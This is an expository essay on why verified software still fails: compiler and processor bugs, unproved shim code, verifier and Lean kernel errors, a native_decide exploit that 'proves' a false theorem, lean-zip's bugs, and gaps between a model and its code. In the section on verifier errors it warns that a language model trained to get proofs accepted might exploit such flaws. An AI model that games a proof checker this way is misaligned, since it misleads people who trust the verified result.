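The GCC compiler in one release of Ubuntu Linux turned `foo` into a program that returns 1. A correct proof that `foo` returns 0 according to the rules of C would not hold for the compiled program on the user's machine.

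*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each of which prints a number computed from its final variables. The researchers compiled every program with several compilers and compared the printed numbers. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if the C standard allows a single result for each program, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behavior, such as signed overflow. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

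CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. The testing tool Csmith found six errors in its front end, a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover. One error made the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` evaluate to 0. The correct result is 1, because `1 && x` is always 0 or 1.

Two other errors came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor's assembly language. One PowerPC instruction reserves memory and stores the amount in 16 bits, but the model did not include this limit. CompCert therefore produced instructions with amounts such as −44,432, which do not fit in 16 bits. The proof was valid only for a processor that accepts such instructions. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into binary code, rejected them, so no faulty program resulted.

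CompCert's developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find any wrong code from the development version, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. They had found errors in the optimization stages of all the other compilers and none in CompCert's. This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, at least for the parts of C that Csmith covered, which did not include floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions.

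Ordinary compilers still contain errors. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) lists new errors in the Rust compiler and in Linux's eBPF verifier, which determines whether a small program may run inside the kernel. Proofs about compiled code, such as those by Anthropic and Theorem, avoid the risk of compiler errors but depend on a model of the processor.

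The processor can be wrong too. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium learned that it miscalculated some divisions. It gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, instead of 1.33382. No proof about source code or machine instructions would have revealed this, because such proofs assume that the division instruction divides correctly.

### Libraries, callers and memory

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service can survive if one fails. Their proofs, written in Dafny or Coq (now called Rocq), cover the protocol the servers use to coordinate. A layer of code called the *shim* connects the proved part to the network and the disk. In Verdi and Chapar, the shim was unproved.

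The researchers read the code and ran it with a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. They also checked whether a bug in one system existed in the others. They spent more than eight months looking for protocol errors.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in two pieces |
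| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted any program after the prover crashed |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeated the condition that the program had just tested |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in the three verified systems. A sample of one year's bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12. The researchers warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users to report problems. Three systems are also too few to show much about verified software in general. Still, the researchers searched hardest where the proofs applied and found no errors there, though they found many in the small amount of code at the edges.

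One of Chapar's faults came from a library. Chapar sent messages between servers using a standard function of the programming language OCaml. If a message was too large for a network packet, sending failed, but the beginning of the message stayed in the library's buffer. The next message was added to it, and the two could form a correctly formatted packet with contents that no client had sent. Other servers accepted the packet and stored its data. The library's documentation did not mention the leftover data, so an environment model based on it would have missed the problem. Users at least have a chance to notice a simplification that is documented, such as the placeholder that ESBMC-Python returns for every square root.

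Verdi relied on a wrong assumption about its clients. Its server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not handle line breaks inside a client's data. A client could therefore hide a second command in the data of the first, and the server carried out both. The server then sent two replies where the client expected one, so later requests received the answers to earlier ones.

The bug closest to the proved code was a crash in a recursive function that Coq had generated from verified definitions. The function collected the requests that a server had missed while offline. With more than 500,000 missed requests, it made enough nested calls to use up the stack, the memory set aside for function calls. A recovering server could bring down the whole service by crashing one server after another. Coq's logic does not account for the memory that recursion uses, so the proof of correctness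 did not rule out the crash.

Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The Verdi and Chapar proofs were not meant to show that servers keep responding, so these bugs did not contradict their theorems. The researchers also wrote tests, aimed mainly at the boundary between proved and unproved code, that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The boundary is usually a few hundred lines long, so testing it takes little work compared with the proofs.

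### Time and sensors

Most program proofs leave out time as well as memory. The second section proved that the division program terminates, but not how soon. If x is the largest signed 64-bit number and y is 1, the loop runs about 9.2 × 10^18 times, which takes 292 years at a billion passes per second. The proof of total correctness is valid for this input, but a user waiting for the answer would consider the program a failure. A controller for a brake or a pump needs a separate argument that each result arrives in time.

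A proof about a robot also depends on the robot's sensors. The corrected program in the section on plans never sends a speed command right after `pedestrian_observed()` returns true. If low sun blinds the camera and the function returns false with someone in the road, the robot drives on. The program still satisfies its rule, because "pedestrian" in the formula means what the sensor reports. The model checker tried every sequence of sensor readings, but its model could not represent a wrong reading. The designer could add the pedestrian's true position to the model and let the sensor sometimes miss the pedestrian. The rule about the real pedestrian would then fail, and the designer would have to decide how many misses to allow and how to test whether the camera stays within that limit.

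### Errors in the verifier

IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, had a small mistake that could invalidate every proof in the project. For each source file, NuBuild ran Dafny and searched its output for the line giving the number of errors. If it found that line, it did not check whether the prover had crashed. But when the prover crashed, Dafny printed both a crash message and an error count of zero, because the prover had found no errors. NuBuild then built the program, even if the program asserted "false". The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash on startup because its libraries were incompatible. The fix was to check for the crash message first.

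Interactive provers such as Lean and Rocq limit the effect of such mistakes by relying on the kernel, a small program that checks each step, to determine whether a proof is valid. Errors elsewhere in the software do no harm as long as the kernel is correct and actually checks the proof.

Lean's developers fixed two errors in its kernel in July 2026. Lean's (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could get it to accept a proof of "false", from which anything can be proved. The error did not affect comparator, the tool recommended for checking untrusted proofs. Six days later, Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.32.2 described a second error, found by Ramana Kumar, that did affect comparator.

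One defense is to check each proof with several independently written kernels. The external checker nanoda did not have the second error, but it had recently contained a different one. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both errors, so two kernels with different errors could have accepted the same false theorem.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that did not need a kernel error. When Lean's function for cutting a piece out of a text was given an astronomically large starting position, its logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original. Lean's `native_decide` command proves a claim by running compiled code, so it could prove that the piece was the whole text, while ordinary reasoning could prove that it was empty. This contradiction was enough to "prove"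 Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and a reader who knew to check would have seen an extra one for the compiled code.

All these proofs rely on errors that someone writing an honest proof would be unlikely to run into. Proofs from language models deserve more caution, because a model trained to get proofs accepted might come across one and exploit it. Trail of Bits found the text-cutting error while using GPT-5.6 for code review, so current models can help find such errors.

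### A verified compression library with two bugs

The best-documented defects of 2026 in a program proved by language models concern lean-zip, a compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems says that for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find bugs in a program that had been proved correct in Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the program would not know it was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105 million executions, and found two bugs. Both were outside the scope of the agent-written proofs.

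The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. An archive records the size of each file it contains, and the program requested that much memory without comparing the number with the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive that listed several exabytes of contents crashed the program.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, using the extra 24 for its own records. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then tried to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. This is the same kind of overflow as in Ethereum's square root, and it affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

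The fuzzers found no memory error in lean-zip's own Lean code, which is impressive for software that reads untrusted files. The theorem above only partly explains this result, because it covers only data that the library itself has compressed, and an attacker would send something else. Lean's own memory rules provide much of the protection against such files. Some defects in machine-verified code are harder to trace, such as the unexplained test failures of VCG's programs.

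### Proofs about a model of the code

The theorems about lean-zip refer to the same definitions that Lean compiles into the program. Most software is written in other languages, so a Lean proof has to be about a Lean version of the code, which raises the same problem as TrustedCode's translations into WhyML.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes work that Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, reported in September 2026. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which simultaneous operations run.

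Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real and call the method excellent for finding them, but they deny that such a run shows whether the code is correct. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and benefits if customers believe that experts are still necessary, but their argument holds regardless. If Claude reads a TypeScript program and writes a Lean version, that version is Claude's interpretation of the program. It may omit what happens after an error, or assume that a function is never called again before it finishes.

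Such mistakes do less harm to bug reports, because a programmer can check each report against the real code. A proof about the model applies to the real program only if every run of the program corresponds to some run of the model. Then, if no run of the model breaks a safety rule, no run of the program does either. Showing this correspondence is called proving *refinement*, and it can be harder than proving the theorem.

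SysMoBench, a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, measured how well language models write TLA+ descriptions of real systems. Nearly all the descriptions were valid TLA+, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the code. When asked to describe etcd, a widely used database, Claude essentially reproduced the description in the paper that introduced Raft, the protocol etcd uses.

In another case, the code of the coordination service ZooKeeper keeps only the latest vote from each server, while the model's description kept all of them. Suppose there are three servers and a candidate needs two votes. Server 1 votes for A and then changes to B, and server 2 votes for A. A has only one vote in the real system but two in the description, so the description allows a win that cannot happen. The opposite mistake, discarding votes that the code keeps, could hide a real error and let a proof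 succeed.

Human programmers also depart from verified designs. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, argues in *finding bugs in raft implementations* that production code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions, whatever someone has proved about the design.

There are several ways to connect a model to its code:

- A fixed program can do the translation, as in ESBMC-Python. Its developers can also prove it correct, as CompCert's did for a compiler.
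- One can test the model against the original on generated inputs, which is cheap but proves nothing.
- One can prove that a function and its model are equivalent, as the engineers at category.xyz did for Monad's balance checks.

A presentation by the developers of Lean (2026) describes a Google project that takes the first route for Rust, using a translator called Aeneas. Operations that cannot be analyzed appear as axioms with preconditions and postconditions, so readers can see what the proof assumes.

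Finding bugs may not require formalizing the code. In Anthropic tests reported by Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in open-source libraries. It found 11 through ordinary agent code review and 8 by writing informal correctness proofs, which no tool checks. When the researchers told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow, it found all 21 with proofs and 20 with code review. Twenty-one bugs are a small sample, and newer models remembered some of the older bugs from training. Still, knowing the rule mattered far more than the method, and an ordinary review might well have found some of the 16 problems in the Agent SDK. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports a similar project with almost no human work, which produced more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot, though the relevance of the theorems is harder to confirm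 than the bugs.

### Two older objections

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians need more than a written proof to believe a theorem. They come to believe it as colleagues read the proof, explain it to others and use the result in their own work, because this tends to expose mistakes. The paper argues that proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody reads them and their mistakes stay hidden.

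Machine checking addresses the part of this objection about errors in a proof's steps, because a kernel checks every line, including the tedious ones. Even mathematicians now rely on this. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which no one can read. The organization that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result.

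Human readers don't catch every error either. Many people read Bentley's proof of binary search without noticing its false assumption, though a proof kernel would have accepted it too, because its steps were correct. The Riemann Hypothesis can be stated in a few lines with definitions that mathematicians have used for over a century, but a program's specification and environment model may run to thousands of lines that only one project uses. People still have to read those lines, so the objection still largely applies to software. Lipton's own blog later published some evidence in favor of verification. Its 2019 post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* quotes the finding that CompCert lacked the optimization errors found in every other compiler tested.

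The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that we can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and we have to observe a physical process to learn what it will do. A proof therefore can't guarantee what will happen when the program runs.

A kernel checks only logic, so it cannot establish whether the model in a proof matches the real machine. The usual reply is that verification was never meant to do this. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model and relies on measurements for the strength of the steel. The calculation is still useful because it leaves less to measure. Since 1988, researchers have also extended proofs from source code to compilers, compiled programs and processor designs.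 A proof about the Pentium's design could have caught its division error, which was present in every chip of that design, but could not have ruled out a defect in one particular chip.
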